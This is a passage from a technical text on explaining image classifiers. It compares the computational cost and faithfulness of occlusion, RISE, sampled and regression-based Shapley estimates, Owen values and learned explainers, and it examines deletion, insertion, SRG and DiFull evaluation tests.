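Transformers allow a different way to save computation if the method drops tokens instead of painting over patches. A pass with half the tokens takes at most about half the computation of a full pass. Shapley methods benefit because they hide half the image on average, while occlusion drops one token in 196 and saves almost nothing.

Krypton's approach also fails for a random coalition in a convolutional network. If half of the patches change and are scattered across the image, the areas they affect merge within a few layers, leaving little to reuse. But some Shapley methods reveal the regions one at a time in a given order, so each image differs from the previous one by a single region. A program could in principle store the network's internal values for the previous image and update only the affected part. It would have to process the images within each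 order sequentially, so it would need to run many orders in parallel to use a graphics processor fully.

### Random masks

Sampling methods reduce the number of passes instead of their cost. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, use random masks:

1. Take a small grid, such as 8 by 8 cells, and make each cell visible with probability p.
2. Enlarge the grid to 252 by 252 pixels with smooth transitions between cells, then crop a window of 224 by 224 at a random offset.
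3. Multiply the photograph by the mask, which fades the hidden parts to black, and record the class score.
4. After N masks, give each pixel the sum of (class score × mask value at that pixel), divided by N and by the average mask value.

Each mask is drawn at random on a small grid and then smoothly enlarged. Masks that switch single pixels on and off at random can disturb the classifier's score through tiny changes, and there are 2^50,176 of them, so a sample covers them poorly. The smooth enlargement also avoids sharp edges.

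Each forward pass provides information about every pixel, because each mask assigns a value to every pixel. The number of passes needed therefore doesn't rise directly with the number of regions. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses 4,000 masks per image, which take four seconds to evaluate at the assumed speed.

The result is not an estimate of the Shapley value. As Covert and colleagues show, a pixel's number is the mean score of the images in which it is visible, so even an irrelevant pixel gets a positive number. If the cells are simply on or off and the mask has no random offset, the number for region i is

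(mean score of all masked images) + (1 − p) · f(p),

where f(p) is the region's expected marginal contribution when each of the other regions is visible with probability p. The first term is the same for every region, so RISE ranks regions by f(p). With p = ½ this is the ranking by Banzhaf value.

The formula also adds avoidable noise because it divides by the expected number of times a cell appears instead of the actual number. With 4,000 masks and p = ½, a cell appears 2,000 times on average, with a standard deviation of about 32. If the mean class score is 0.5, this variation alone shifts the cell's value by about 0.008, which may be more than a small patch contributes. Dividing by the actual count would remove this error without more model evaluations.

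### Random reveal orders

Reveal-order sampling estimates the Shapley value directly from its definition as an average over orders. It starts with the baseline image, reveals the regions one at a time in random order, and runs the classifier after each step. It credits each region with the change in score when that region appears. The method repeats this for m orders and averages the results for each region.

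Each order takes one pass per region, so 100 orders of 64 patches take 6,400 passes, or about six seconds. The changes within one order always add up to v(N) − v(∅), so the estimates have the correct total from the first order onwards, even when the individual values are inaccurate.

Each estimated Shapley value has a typical error of σ/√m, where m is the number of sampled orders and σ is the standard deviation of the region's contribution across orders. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many passes. In the zebra example, where any one of ten striped regions is enough for the classifier, a striped region's contribution is 1 in a tenth of the orders and 0 in the rest. Its Shapley value is 0.1 and σ is 0.3, so 100 orders give a typical error of 0.03, nearly a third of the value. If the picture has only those ten regions, sampling 100 orders takes 1,000 passes, barely fewer than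 the 1,024 needed for an exact calculation over all coalitions.

A guarantee for every region at once costs much more. Ma, Yang and Townsend (2026), in *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation*, derive a bound for sampled orders which, applied to a whole image, says that with probability 1 − δ no region's error exceeds

R √(ln(2n/δ) / 2m),

where R is the width of the range in which the contributions lie. For 64 patches, 100 orders, δ = 0.05 and contributions between −0.5 and 0.5, the bound is 0.2. Lowering it to 0.01 takes about 39,000 orders, or 2.5 million passes and 42 minutes. The bound covers the worst case, and actual errors are usually much smaller. For single pixels, though, the numbers do become large in practice. Ancona and colleagues needed about 6 million evaluations and four hours to get reference values for 50 handwritten digits of 784 pixels each.

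Running each order backwards as well improves the estimate with little computation. Every other region appears before region i in exactly one of the two orders. If regions interact only in pairs, the average of the two orders therefore includes half of each interaction involving region i, as the Shapley value does. For 64 patches, 128 passes would then give the exact Shapley values. Real classifiers also have interactions among three or more regions, so one pair of orders isn't enough.

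Ancona and colleagues' method, DASP, avoids sampling. For each region and each coalition size, it treats the set of visible regions as random and calculates how the mean and spread of the internal values pass through the network. This takes on the order of n² evaluations for n regions, or fewer if the user tests only some coalition sizes. In their experiments, sampling needed far more evaluations to reach the same accuracy. But DASP assumes the internal values are normally distributed, and more computing doesn't remove the error from this assumption. It also requires a special version of every layer in the network.

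### KernelSHAP's regression

KernelSHAP obtains Shapley values by fitting an additive model to the scores of masked images. It looks for the numbers φᵢ that minimise

Σ_S w(S) · [v(S) − v(∅) − Σ φᵢ]²,

where the inner sum runs over the regions visible in S. The fit must also satisfy the condition that all φᵢ add up to v(N) − v(∅). With s visible regions out of n, the weight is

w(S) = (n − 1) / [(n choose s) · s · (n − s)].

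If the outer sum includes every coalition except the empty and complete ones, the solution is exactly the Shapley value. KernelSHAP uses a sample:

1. Run the classifier on the intact image and on the baseline.
2. Draw coalitions with probabilities proportional to w(S).
3. Run the classifier on each of them.
4. Solve the regression for all φᵢ together.

KernelSHAP's weights are largest for images that show very few patches or nearly all of them. For 64 patches, about 11% of the draws show a single patch, another 11% hide a single patch, and only 0.7% show exactly 32. According to Ma and colleagues, the SHAP library by default evaluates 2n + 2,048 coalitions, and the first 2n are all the images with one region visible and all the images with one region hidden. The images with one region hidden are the complete set of occlusion images, so a default KernelSHAP run already includes the evaluations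 needed for an occlusion map, and both maps can be reported.

The errors of the regression fit distinguish the three two-region games from earlier, which all have the same Shapley values. In each game, the fit gives both regions their Shapley value of 0.45, so it predicts a score of 0.45 for region A alone. This is correct in the additive game, but the true score is 0.8 in the redundant game and 0 in the synergistic game. Computing these errors requires no extra passes, but a heat map normally omits them.

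For the digits, Ancona and colleagues found KernelSHAP less accurate than reveal-order sampling with the same number of evaluations. They suspect that its assumption of linearity is the cause. But the weighted fit converges to the Shapley values for any classifier, so the assumption can't cause errors in the long run. A simpler explanation is that a regression with 784 unknowns needs many more than 784 masked images to give a stable solution.

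Newer estimators change how the coalitions are drawn. Leverage SHAP, which Christopher Musco and R. Teal Witter presented in 2025, keeps KernelSHAP's regression but draws every coalition size equally often and corrects the weights to match. It guarantees a good fit with slightly more than n coalitions, in proportion to n log n. The 2026 estimator of Liu and colleagues starts from Guillermo Owen's formula for averaging over visibility levels. The older methods are still common. In 2026, Ma and colleagues' comparison methods included KernelSHAP, with about 2,800 to 3,700 passes per image, and RISE, with about 8,000.

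### What the Owen value costs

The Owen value, which shows or hides other groups as wholes, needs fewer coalitions if the groups form a deep tree. Rashid and colleagues derive the cost for a tree in which every region splits into two halves, T₁ and T₂. Suppose that the program has already scored a set of visible regions Q with and without the whole region. To split the region it needs two new scores, v(Q ∪ T₁) and v(Q ∪ T₂). It then has four smaller problems of the same kind, because it must examine each half once with the other half hidden and once with it visible. The number of passes for a tree of depth d is therefore

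a(d) = 4 · a(d − 1) + 2, with a(0) = 0,

which gives a(d) = ⅔(4^d − 1). (The published solution has d − 1 in the exponent, which would make the first split free.) For four regions the formula gives 10 passes. With the blank and intact images that makes 12 of the 16 coalitions, and the missing four are the ones that show one region from each group.

An exact Owen value for a balanced tree of depth d takes about two thirds of 4^d passes. Rashid and colleagues describe this number as exponential, and it is exponential in d, but the tree has n = 2^d regions at the bottom, so the number of passes grows only as n². For single pixels, n² is about 2.5 billion, so an exact Owen value takes 1.7 billion passes, or 19 days. For 64 patches, it takes only 2,732 passes, including the blank and intact images, and less than three seconds. An exact Shapley value for the same patches would take 585 million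 years.

| Method, for 64 patches | Forward passes | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 65 | 0.07 seconds | Exact |
| Occlusion of every patch and every pair | 2,081 | 2.1 seconds | Exact |
| KernelSHAP, library default | 2,176 | 2.2 seconds | Estimate |
| Owen value, balanced tree | 2,732 | 2.7 seconds | Exact |
| RISE, 4,000 masks | 4,000 | 4 seconds | Estimate |
| Reveal-order sampling, 100 orders | 6,400 | 6.4 seconds | Estimate |

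At this resolution, computing time is a weak reason to prefer occlusion for a single photograph, but it becomes a strong one when filling the gaps is slow. A diffusion model that needs five days for 50,000 images would take about 9 minutes to fill the gaps for occlusion and 15 hours for the 100 reveal orders.

The Owen value needs few model evaluations only with some trees. Ma and colleagues work with satellite images that have up to 13 colour channels, and they group the channels by position in a grid of 64 cells. With these two levels, a channel can be combined with any selection of the other 63 cells, so an exact Owen value is as infeasible to compute as an exact Shapley value. Their sampled version takes 76,800 evaluations for an image with six channels and 166,400 for one with 13.

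The researchers' method keeps all the other cells visible and averages only over the channels within one cell, which makes it a mixture of occlusion and the Shapley value. With six channels, sampling takes up to 4,480 passes, 6% of the number needed for the sampled Owen value. Six channels have only 64 combinations, so by the researchers' way of counting, an exact calculation for all 64 cells would take 4,096 passes, fewer than sampling.

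For finer maps, ShapBPT and the SHAP library's Partition Explainer save passes by splitting only the regions with the largest attributions. Each split takes two passes per context, and the number of contexts doubles at every level of the tree. Rashid and colleagues tested budgets of 100, 500 and 1,000 passes. A budget of 1,000 completes five levels, or 32 regions, if it is spread evenly, and eight levels if it is concentrated on one branch, which ends in a region of about 196 pixels. Following one branch down to a single pixel takes about 131,000 passes. The maps therefore consist of regions, even though they assign a number to each pixel.

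Splitting the regions with the largest attributions first can also miss important parts of the image. If one half of a region raises the score by 0.5 and the other half lowers it by 0.5, the region's total is zero, so the program leaves it whole and gives every pixel in it an attribution of zero.

### Networks trained to output Shapley values

All of these methods start from scratch for each photograph. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, instead train a second network, the explainer, which takes an image and outputs an attribution for every region in a single pass. It would be too expensive to train the explainer on correct Shapley values, so they use KernelSHAP's regression as the training objective:

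1. Pick an image, a class and a random coalition S, drawn with KernelSHAP's weights.
2. Let the explainer predict an attribution for each region.
3. Add the same amount to every attribution, so that they sum to v(N) − v(∅).
4. Compare the sum over the visible regions with v(S) − v(∅), and adjust the explainer to reduce the squared difference.

If the explainer is flexible enough and has enough data, minimising the average squared difference makes it output exact Shapley values, even though no single comparison reveals one. Jethani and colleagues also prove that the correction in step 3 always brings the estimates closer to the true values.

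In their tests on three tabular datasets with 12 to 96 features, KernelSHAP needed between 1,200 and 2,000 evaluations to match the accuracy of the explainer's single pass. KernelSHAP became more accurate with more evaluations, whereas the explainer's error on a given input is fixed. Users of sampling methods can also estimate the error from the spread of the samples, but the explainer outputs only the values. A large correction in step 3 shows that the explainer's original prediction was wrong, and checking its size takes little computation. However, a small correction is only weak evidence that the prediction was accurate, because errors in different regions can cancel.

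A learned explainer shifts computation from explanation to training. Jethani and colleagues used 32 to 64 coalitions per example for tabular data. If an image explainer used 32 and went through 10,000 photographs 100 times, it would need 32 million classifier passes, or nine hours at the assumed speed, plus the work of updating the explainer. KernelSHAP could explain about 14,700 photographs with the same number of passes. Training an explainer is therefore worthwhile for a hospital that processes scans all day, but not for a developer who wants to examine fifty unusual predictions. The explainer is also least trustworthy on unusual predictions, since it has learned from ordinary images.

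By default, FastSHAP also needs a surrogate network that learns to reproduce the classifier's predictions from masked inputs, which makes v(S) an approximation of the conditional value function. The explainer's attributions can then credit regions that the classifier doesn't use. Training the explainer with a fixed baseline instead avoids this, and on a marketing dataset the explainer was accurate with either choice. ViT Shapley, which Ian Covert, Chanwoo Kim and Su-In Lee published in 2023, applies the same training objective to vision transformers.

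Enouen and Liu's InstaSHAP replaces the explainer with an additive model that has a separate function for each region or small group of regions. During training, the model sums only the functions whose regions are all visible. After training, a region's Shapley value is the output of its own function plus an equal share of the output of each group function that includes it. On artificial data with ten features, InstaSHAP approximated the Shapley values more accurately than FastSHAP.

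InstaSHAP's single pass gives the Shapley values of an additive model, whose structure is a disadvantage for photographs. FastSHAP's number for a patch can depend on the whole image, but in the simplest version of InstaSHAP it depends only on the patch itself. A patch of stripes should get 1 if it is the only evidence for a zebra and 0.1 if nine other patches could replace it, but this version has to give it the same number in both pictures. Adding functions for groups of patches relaxes this restriction but doesn't remove it. The additive model was a poor substitute for the classifier when Enouen and Liu sorted photographs of birds into 37 families instead of 200 species. Their ResNet-50 was right 81.8% of the time and the additive model 53.7%, or 66.8% with groups of 3 by 3 patches. The Shapley maps of the additive models also looked noticeably different from those of the ResNet.

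## Which attributions best predict the model's behaviour

Researchers can test how well an attribution map predicts changes in the classifier's score by hiding parts of the image. In a deletion test, they hide regions in order of attribution, from highest to lowest, and plot the classifier's score after each step until the whole image is hidden. If the map ranks the important regions first, the score drops early and the area under the curve is small. An insertion test starts from the baseline image and reveals the highest-ranked regions first, so a good map produces a large area.

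*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) traces the deletion test, which many researchers call pixel flipping, to Wojciech Samek and colleagues in 2015. Samek's group also proposed hiding the least important pixels first. With a good map, the score then stays high for as long as possible. If the baseline is the same, this version goes through the same images as the insertion test in reverse order, so the areas under the two score curves are equal.

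### A short curve

An example photograph has three regions: two patches of zebra stripes, A and B, and some grass. Either patch raises the score to 0.8, and adding the other has no further effect. The grass always adds 0.1. Occlusion and Shapley values both give the grass 0.1, but occlusion gives each patch 0, while the Shapley value of each patch is 0.4. The table uses the average of the four scores as the area.

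| Ranking | Scores while hiding | Deletion area | Scores while revealing | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion: grass, A, B | 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0 | 0.625 | 0, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.475 |
| Shapley: A, B, grass | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 0.475 | 0, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.625 |

The Shapley ranking does better on both tests because it has a lower deletion area and a higher insertion area. But occlusion does better at the first deletion step, where hiding the grass lowers the score to 0.8 and hiding a patch of stripes doesn't change it.

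The first deletion step hides one region of the complete image. Occlusion ranks regions by the effect of hiding each one, so no other ranking can do better at this step if the test uses the same regions and baseline. The first insertion step shows one region against the baseline, so no ranking can do better there than one based on the effect of showing each region by itself. Later steps hide or show more regions, but only in a single order.

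*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) points out that most of the score in a deletion or insertion test comes from the first few patches. It favours deletion because that test starts with images close to the original photograph, whereas insertion starts with images that are almost entirely baseline and therefore most exposed to missingness bias.

Another test also checks the size of the attributions. *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (2022) hides sets of 20% of the regions and measures the correlation between the fall in the score and the importance of the hidden regions. In the zebra example, the result depends on the size of the set. Hiding one region lowers the score by 0, 0 or 0.1, depending on the region. Occlusion predicts these falls perfectly, while the Shapley values have a correlation of −1 with them.

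Hiding two regions reverses the result. The score falls by 0.1 if one of the two is the grass and by 0.8 if both are stripes. Adding up the Shapley values predicts falls of 0.5 and 0.8, a correlation of 1. Adding up the occlusion results predicts 0.1 and 0, a correlation of −1. (The Shapley prediction of 0.5 is still far from the true 0.1, which a correlation doesn't reveal.)

Wang and Wang (2022) argue in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* that a test is fair only if its goal is compatible with the goal of the method. A developer who wants to know how the prediction changes when the dog's owner is removed from the image needs only the first step of a deletion test. An insertion test is more useful for finding a small set of regions that is enough for the model to predict the label.

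On real benchmarks, too, the best method depends on the measure. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) compared methods on three collections of satellite images. Occlusion ranked first on two of them when the measure was a correlation between attributions and falls in the classifier's score. On one of those two, Grad-CAM ranked first when the measure involved hiding whole segments in order. Occlusion and LIME were the only methods compared that hide parts of the image, so the results don't show how Shapley estimates would have done.

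### The filling changes the winner

These tests also need a baseline, and changing it can reorder the methods. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) compared three methods on handwritten digits: a simple gradient map, KernelSHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score backwards through the network, layer by layer. Lower scores are better. Replacing pixels with random noise gave scores of 20.23 for the gradient map, 23.94 for KernelSHAP and 25.19 for LRP. Blurring the pixels instead moved LRP from last to first with 19.31, ahead of the gradient map at 22.96 and KernelSHAP at 24.87.

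A researcher can also choose how many pixels to hide at a time, how to normalise the attributions and how to turn the curve into one number. Wickstrøm and colleagues show that someone could search for settings that make a favoured method win. They suggest ranking the methods under many settings and averaging the ranks.

Even a random ranking of pixels sometimes does better than an attribution method in ablation tests. Wang and Wang hid pixels of ImageNet photographs in the order given by Grad-CAM and in random order, and the accuracy of a VGG-16 network fell faster with the random order. This is probably because randomly chosen pixels are scattered, so hiding them damages the texture of the whole picture, while Grad-CAM's top pixels form one compact area.

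The three researchers who developed PredDiff have studied this problem in the most detail. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, set up 40 versions of the pixel-flipping test by combining:

- five fillings: the average colour, content from a random training image, a colour taken from the same picture, simple inpainting from the surrounding pixels, and a diffusion model
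- four numbers of regions: 25, 100, 500 and 5,000
- two versions of ResNet-50, one with standard training and one with a modern training recipe.

One study ranked LRP, several gradient methods and a random map on 100 ImageNet photographs, using 40 versions of the test. The versions produced 17 different rankings when the most influential regions were hidden first, and 23 when the least influential were hidden first. Someone could therefore promote a particular method by choosing a version that favoured it.

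### A score for fillings and a combined measure

To compare fillings, Blücher and colleagues hide regions in random order and average the probability of the original class across all levels of masking. They call this average the R-OMS score, for "reference out-of-model-scope". A high score means that the network still gives the original class a high probability when much of the picture is hidden, which they take as a sign that its outputs are reliable.

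Filling the removed regions with a diffusion model gave the highest scores. Filling them with content from random training images did badly, presumably because the content, though natural, contradicted what was still visible. The ResNet-50 with the modern training recipe stayed confident even when much of the picture was a flat average colour, so missingness bias depends on how a network was trained. For a vision transformer, filling with the diffusion model had almost the same effect as dropping tokens. The choice of filling affected the score most (a typical spread of 0.188), followed by the number of regions (0.074), the model (0.055) and the shape of the regions (0.037).

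However, as with the Fréchet inception distance, an inpainting program can also get a good R-OMS score by restoring what was hidden.

The R-OMS score helps explain why the rankings disagree. Suppose random hiding gives an average probability of only 0.1. The deletion area can't fall below zero, so even a perfect map can beat a random one by at most 0.1, and small chance differences may decide the ranking. When the least influential regions are hidden first, the margin can be as large as 0.9. A filling that keeps the probability high allows a larger margin in the deletion test and a smaller one in the other test. The experiments followed this pattern. When the R-OMS score was higher, the methods' deletion scores were further apart (a correlation of 0.88) and their scores for hiding the least influential regions first were closer together (−0.92).

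Blücher and colleagues therefore combine the tests into the symmetric relevance gain, or SRG:

SRG = (area when hiding the least influential first) − (area when hiding the most influential first).

With a shared baseline, SRG is the insertion area minus the deletion area. A random map scores zero on average. In the zebra example, the Shapley ranking scores 0.625 − 0.475 = 0.15 and the occlusion ranking scores −0.15. Across the 40 versions of the test, SRG produced 7 rankings, which differed only in the order of neighbouring or low-ranked methods. The variance of LRP's score was more than 0.01 in each separate test and 0.0005 with SRG.

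This makes SRG a better choice than either test alone, but its rankings can be consistent and still be wrong. The 40 versions ranked only gradient methods, LRP and the random map, so they don't show that SRG ranks occlusion and Shapley values consistently.

Both the deletion and insertion tests are needed because regions interact. Picard and colleagues prove that for a simple linear model, a ranking that is optimal for deletion is also optimal for insertion. In the zebra example, however, the best insertion ranking is stripes, grass, stripes, which has an area of 0.65. Its deletion area is also 0.65, the worst possible.

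### Occlusion against Shapley values with the same filling

Blücher and colleagues also compared Shapley values with PredDiff, which hides one region of the complete image, and ArchAttribute, which shows one region alone. They used 25 regions and the standard ResNet-50. The second column of the table gives the SRG in a test that fills gaps by simple inpainting. The third gives the improvement over a random map in a deletion test that fills gaps with a diffusion model.

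| Method | SRG, simple inpainting | Deletion gain, diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, better filling | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Shapley value, average colour | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| One region hidden (PredDiff) | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| One region shown (ArchAttribute) | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| LRP | 0.35 | 0.21 |

The Shapley values came first in both tests. In the SRG test, the best Shapley map, PredDiff and ArchAttribute all used the same inpainting as the test, so the filling doesn't explain the difference between 0.47 and 0.33. The Shapley values scored up to 0.07 lower when their filling differed from the test's, but they still did better than occlusion.

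The lead was much smaller in the deletion test, at 0.22 to 0.18. PredDiff did slightly worse in this test than showing each region alone, although the first deletion step should suit it. Its guaranteed advantage in that step didn't apply, because it had filled the gaps with training images and the test filled them with a diffusion model. Even if it had applied, an advantage in one step out of 25 might have been too small to change the result.

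The comparison doesn't show which method to choose when forward passes are limited. Occlusion, which hides each of the 25 regions once, takes 26 passes. Shapley estimates need far more to converge fully, which is why the researchers used so few regions. LRP needs only one backward pass and scored slightly higher than occlusion in both tests, but it requires access to the network's internals.

### More than 300 combinations

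Another 2024 study, Pihlgren and Främling's *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, used equal numbers of passes. They separated each method into its parts and tested more than 300 combinations of those parts on 1,000 photographs, one for each ImageNet class, and three networks (AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50). The study took close to a billion forward passes.

Each picture was divided into a 7 by 7 grid or about 49 superpixels, and hidden regions were replaced with the average ImageNet colour, faded out towards the edges. The experiments varied which masked images the classifier saw and which formula turned its scores into attributions. The table shows the average SRG, multiplied by 100, for three of the formulas. RISE averages the scores of the images in which a region is visible, while LIME and SHAP fit an additive model.

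| Masked images | Forward passes | RISE | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One region hidden | 50 at most | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| One region visible | 50 at most | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| Random, half hidden on average | 50 | 16.0 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Random, half hidden on average | 400 | 22.9 | 24.1 | 22.3 |
| Random, half hidden on average | 4,000 or 8,000 | 25.6 | 25.8 | 24.0 |
| Fewest hidden or fewest visible first | 50 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
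| Fewest hidden or fewest visible first | 400 | 15.0 | 15.6 | 17.3 |
| Fewest hidden or fewest visible first | 4,000 or 8,000 | 17.8 | 18.2 | 18.8 |

The study's title says that segmentation and smoothing matter more than the choice of method. Smoothing here gives each pixel a weighted average of the attributions of nearby regions. Without smoothing, superpixels raised the SRG by 2.2 to 2.9 points over a grid with the same soft edges. Smoothing added 1.4 to 2.1 points for grids but only 0.5 to 0.8 for superpixels. The best and worst of four formulas (these three and a generalised version of prediction difference analysis) differed by 0.9 to 1.4 points. The title's claim therefore holds for segmentation without smoothing and for smoothing on a grid, but not for smoothing on superpixels.

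In the title, "method" means only the formula. Occlusion and Shapley values differ mainly in which masked images they use, and this choice had the largest effect in the study. The SRG was 13.3 with one region hidden at a time and about 25 with thousands of random masks. The study therefore doesn't justify treating occlusion and averaging over combinations as interchangeable.

Some of that difference comes from using more passes. With 50 passes each, occlusion scored 13.3 and the RISE formula with random masks scored 16.0. RISE with half the regions hidden ranks regions roughly by their Banzhaf values, so averaging over contexts helped a little even with so few passes. LIME and SHAP scored only 6.8 with the same masks. They had to fit 49 attributions and a constant to 50 scores, which left no extra scores to average out the noise. When SHAP started with the images that had the fewest regions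 hidden or the fewest visible, it matched occlusion at 13.3, but nearly all of its images were then the same ones occlusion uses.

The results with more passes are weaker evidence about Shapley values than the column heading suggests. Like KernelSHAP, the fewest-first scheme favours nearly complete and nearly empty images. With 49 regions, though, 400 passes cover only images with at most two regions hidden or at most two left visible, and 8,000 passes raise that limit only to three. The scheme therefore includes no images that are close to half hidden, which KernelSHAP does sample.

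As published, the researchers' version of the SHAP formula multiplies the scores and the attributions by KernelSHAP's weights but leaves the constant unweighted. The solution can therefore differ from the Shapley values even if the classifier is purely additive and the fit includes every coalition.

The test also hides about 11% of the pixels at each step, or between five and six regions, so it never measures the effect of hiding a single region. This removes the built-in advantage that occlusion has in a region-by-region deletion test and favours methods that hide several regions together. Pihlgren and Främling add that nobody knows whether a high SRG makes a map more useful to people.

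Few studies directly compare occlusion with a proper Shapley estimate at the same number of passes. More recent studies tend to vary one method's budget or leave out one of the two. Prabhakaran and colleagues, for example, ran KernelSHAP with 32 to 4,096 coalitions on 200 images and three networks. Its insertion and deletion scores improved quickly at first and levelled off after 1,024 coalitions. This suggests that about a thousand passes are enough to rank the regions they used stably. The Shapley values may still be inaccurate, because insertion and deletion scores depend only on the order of the regions.

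A fair comparison would also let occlusion use all the passes it is allowed. Hiding each of 49 regions in turn takes 50 passes, but 1,226 passes would be enough to hide every pair as well, or to use a much finer grid. Pihlgren and Främling kept the number of regions fixed, so occlusion could not benefit from more passes.

### Searching for the best order

A program can search directly for a high insertion score. Like the version of MoXI that reveals patches, greedy region search repeatedly adds the region that raises the score most. With 64 regions, testing every remaining region at each step takes 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 trials.

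In the zebra example, greedy search picks one patch of stripes, then the grass, then the other patch, because the second patch adds nothing once the first is visible. This ranking has the best insertion area and the worst deletion area. A search can avoid such one-sided results by also scoring the image with the chosen regions hidden, which requires a second forward pass per trial.

A greedy search can miss regions that matter only together, since it adds one at a time. TRACE, introduced in *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* in July 2026, looks for a whole set at once. For image classifiers, it usually looks for the best eight of 64 regions:

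1. Draw 32 random sets of eight regions and run the classifier on each, with everything else hidden.
2. Keep the seven sets with the highest scores.
3. Make the regions that appear often in those seven more likely to be drawn again.
4. Repeat for five rounds in total, and return the best set found.

TRACE tries at most 160 of the about 4.4 billion possible sets, so it may not find the best one. To get a full ranking, the program greedily orders the eight regions in the best set it found, keeps only as many as it needs to reach 80% of the set's score, and then ranks the remaining regions by greedy search.

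The table shows the results for a ResNet-101 on photographs that it classified correctly. PhaseWin is a faster search that doesn't retest every remaining region after every step. The fourth column is the insertion score minus the deletion score, as in SRG.

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Difference | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 0.841 | 0.130 | 0.711 | about 4,080 |
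| TRACE, then greedy search | 0.848 | 0.142 | 0.706 | about 3,730 |
| PhaseWin | 0.804 | 0.148 | 0.656 | about 1,750 |
| RISE | 0.622 | 0.248 | 0.374 | not given |

All three searches did far better than RISE. TRACE slightly improved greedy search's insertion score and saved some passes, but it worsened the deletion score, and greedy search alone did better on the difference between the two scores. The comparison includes neither occlusion nor a Shapley estimate, so it can't show how far either would have fallen behind.

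These methods optimise the measure that is then used to evaluate them. The paper that introduces TRACE describes ordered search as directly optimising what insertion and deletion tests replay. A high insertion score is therefore much weaker evidence for greedy search than for a Shapley map. The deletion score may not be independent of the search either. Greedy search used about twice the 2,080 passes it needs for revealing regions, which suggests that it also scored the images with those regions hidden.

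The paper's control experiments add to the doubt. On 100 photographs and a different network, CLIP ViT-L/14, greedy search had an insertion score of 0.839. Starting from a random set of regions lowered the score only to about 0.826, while starting from TRACE's set raised it to 0.872. TRACE's set clearly helps, but a search can score highly even when it starts from a random one.

The regions TRACE selects also change with the number requested. When it searched for six regions, the top four overlapped by only 43% with the set it found when searching for four. If many different sets can restore the score, no single set can be the complete explanation of the prediction. Some of the variation may also come from the random sampling.

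The objection matters less if the goal is to find a small set of regions that is enough for the prediction. The score on the masked image then directly measures the classifier's behaviour, so it is right to search for a high one. In another test, TRACE chose ten regions of each picture for a model that answers questions about images. Applying that single mask corrected 255 of 270 wrong answers.

A search through thousands of masked images may find one that gets a high score partly because of the shape of the mask or the baseline used to fill the masked pixels. This matters more if someone presents the chosen regions as the reason for the original prediction. Researchers could check for it by running the search with one baseline and testing the result with another. If the score fell sharply, it had probably depended on the first baseline.

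### Tests with known answers

A stricter approach is to build a classifier for which some attributions are certainly wrong. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), Rao, Böhle and Schiele placed four photographs in a 2 by 2 grid and used each method to explain the class of one of them. In an ordinary network, all four photographs can affect the score for that class. If two contain similar dogs, a map that marks both may be correct, because the network may respond to both.

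Their test, DiFull, removes this uncertainty. It passes each photograph through the network separately and gives each its own final classification step, so the other three can't affect its score and any attribution to them is a mistake. A map's result is the share of its positive attribution that falls on the right photograph, which is 1 for a perfect map and 0.25 for one that spreads its attribution evenly. The researchers also put a second photograph of the same class in the opposite corner to catch methods that mark everything that looks like the class.

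Rao and colleagues tested VGG11 and ResNet18 with 2,000 maps per method. Occlusion did well because hiding a disconnected photograph has no effect. It can err only at the borders, where a patch may cover parts of two photographs. RISE did poorly even with 1,000 masks per map. The researchers explain that irrelevant pixels get credit when they happen to share a mask with relevant ones.

More masks would not fully solve this problem, because RISE includes the average score of all masked images in every pixel's value, even in the three irrelevant photographs. Subtracting this constant would not change the ranking of the pixels. The low result is therefore partly due to the constant, and RISE may rank pixels better than DiFull suggests.

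Rao and colleagues did not test a Shapley method, but if no region crosses a border between photographs, the exact Shapley value of every region in a disconnected photograph is zero. This follows from the dummy axiom, because those regions never change the score. Sampling random reveal orders also gives them exactly zero, however few orders it uses. KernelSHAP can give them small nonzero values because it fits all the attributions together from a limited sample. DiFull can therefore expose errors in an estimate, but it can't show whether occlusion or the Shapley value is better. The researchers acknowledge that it also can't show how well a map divides its attribution within the connected photograph.

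A test of explanations can be unreliable even when the model is completely known. Wang and Wang altered a linear classifier of handwritten digits so that the top-left pixel contributed the same amount to every class, and more than any other pixel. The classifier's accuracy stayed at 79.51%, and the exact contributions of its pixels were still a correct explanation. But the share of explanations whose highest-ranked pixel lay on the digit fell from 100% to 0%, so a test that requires this pixel to be on the object would reject correct explanations.

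Artificial models that just add up pixels, such as the one Rashid and colleagues used to test ShapBPT, can't distinguish occlusion from Shapley values either, because both methods give the same attributions for these models. A test that could distinguish them needs a model in which image regions interact, but then the correct attribution depends on the question being asked. In the zebra example, 0 and 0.4 are both correct attributions for a patch of stripes, even though the formula for the score is known exactly.

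Unlike attributions, the scores of new masked images have a single correct value, so researchers could test how well each method predicts them. They could give both methods the same regions, filling and number of passes, then use each to predict how far the score will fall for masks that neither has used. Reporting the errors separately for one, two and five hidden regions, and for half the picture, would show where each method is useful. For the zebra photograph, occlusion would exactly predict the effect of hiding one of the two patches of stripes but miss the effect of hiding both, and the Shapley values would do the opposite.
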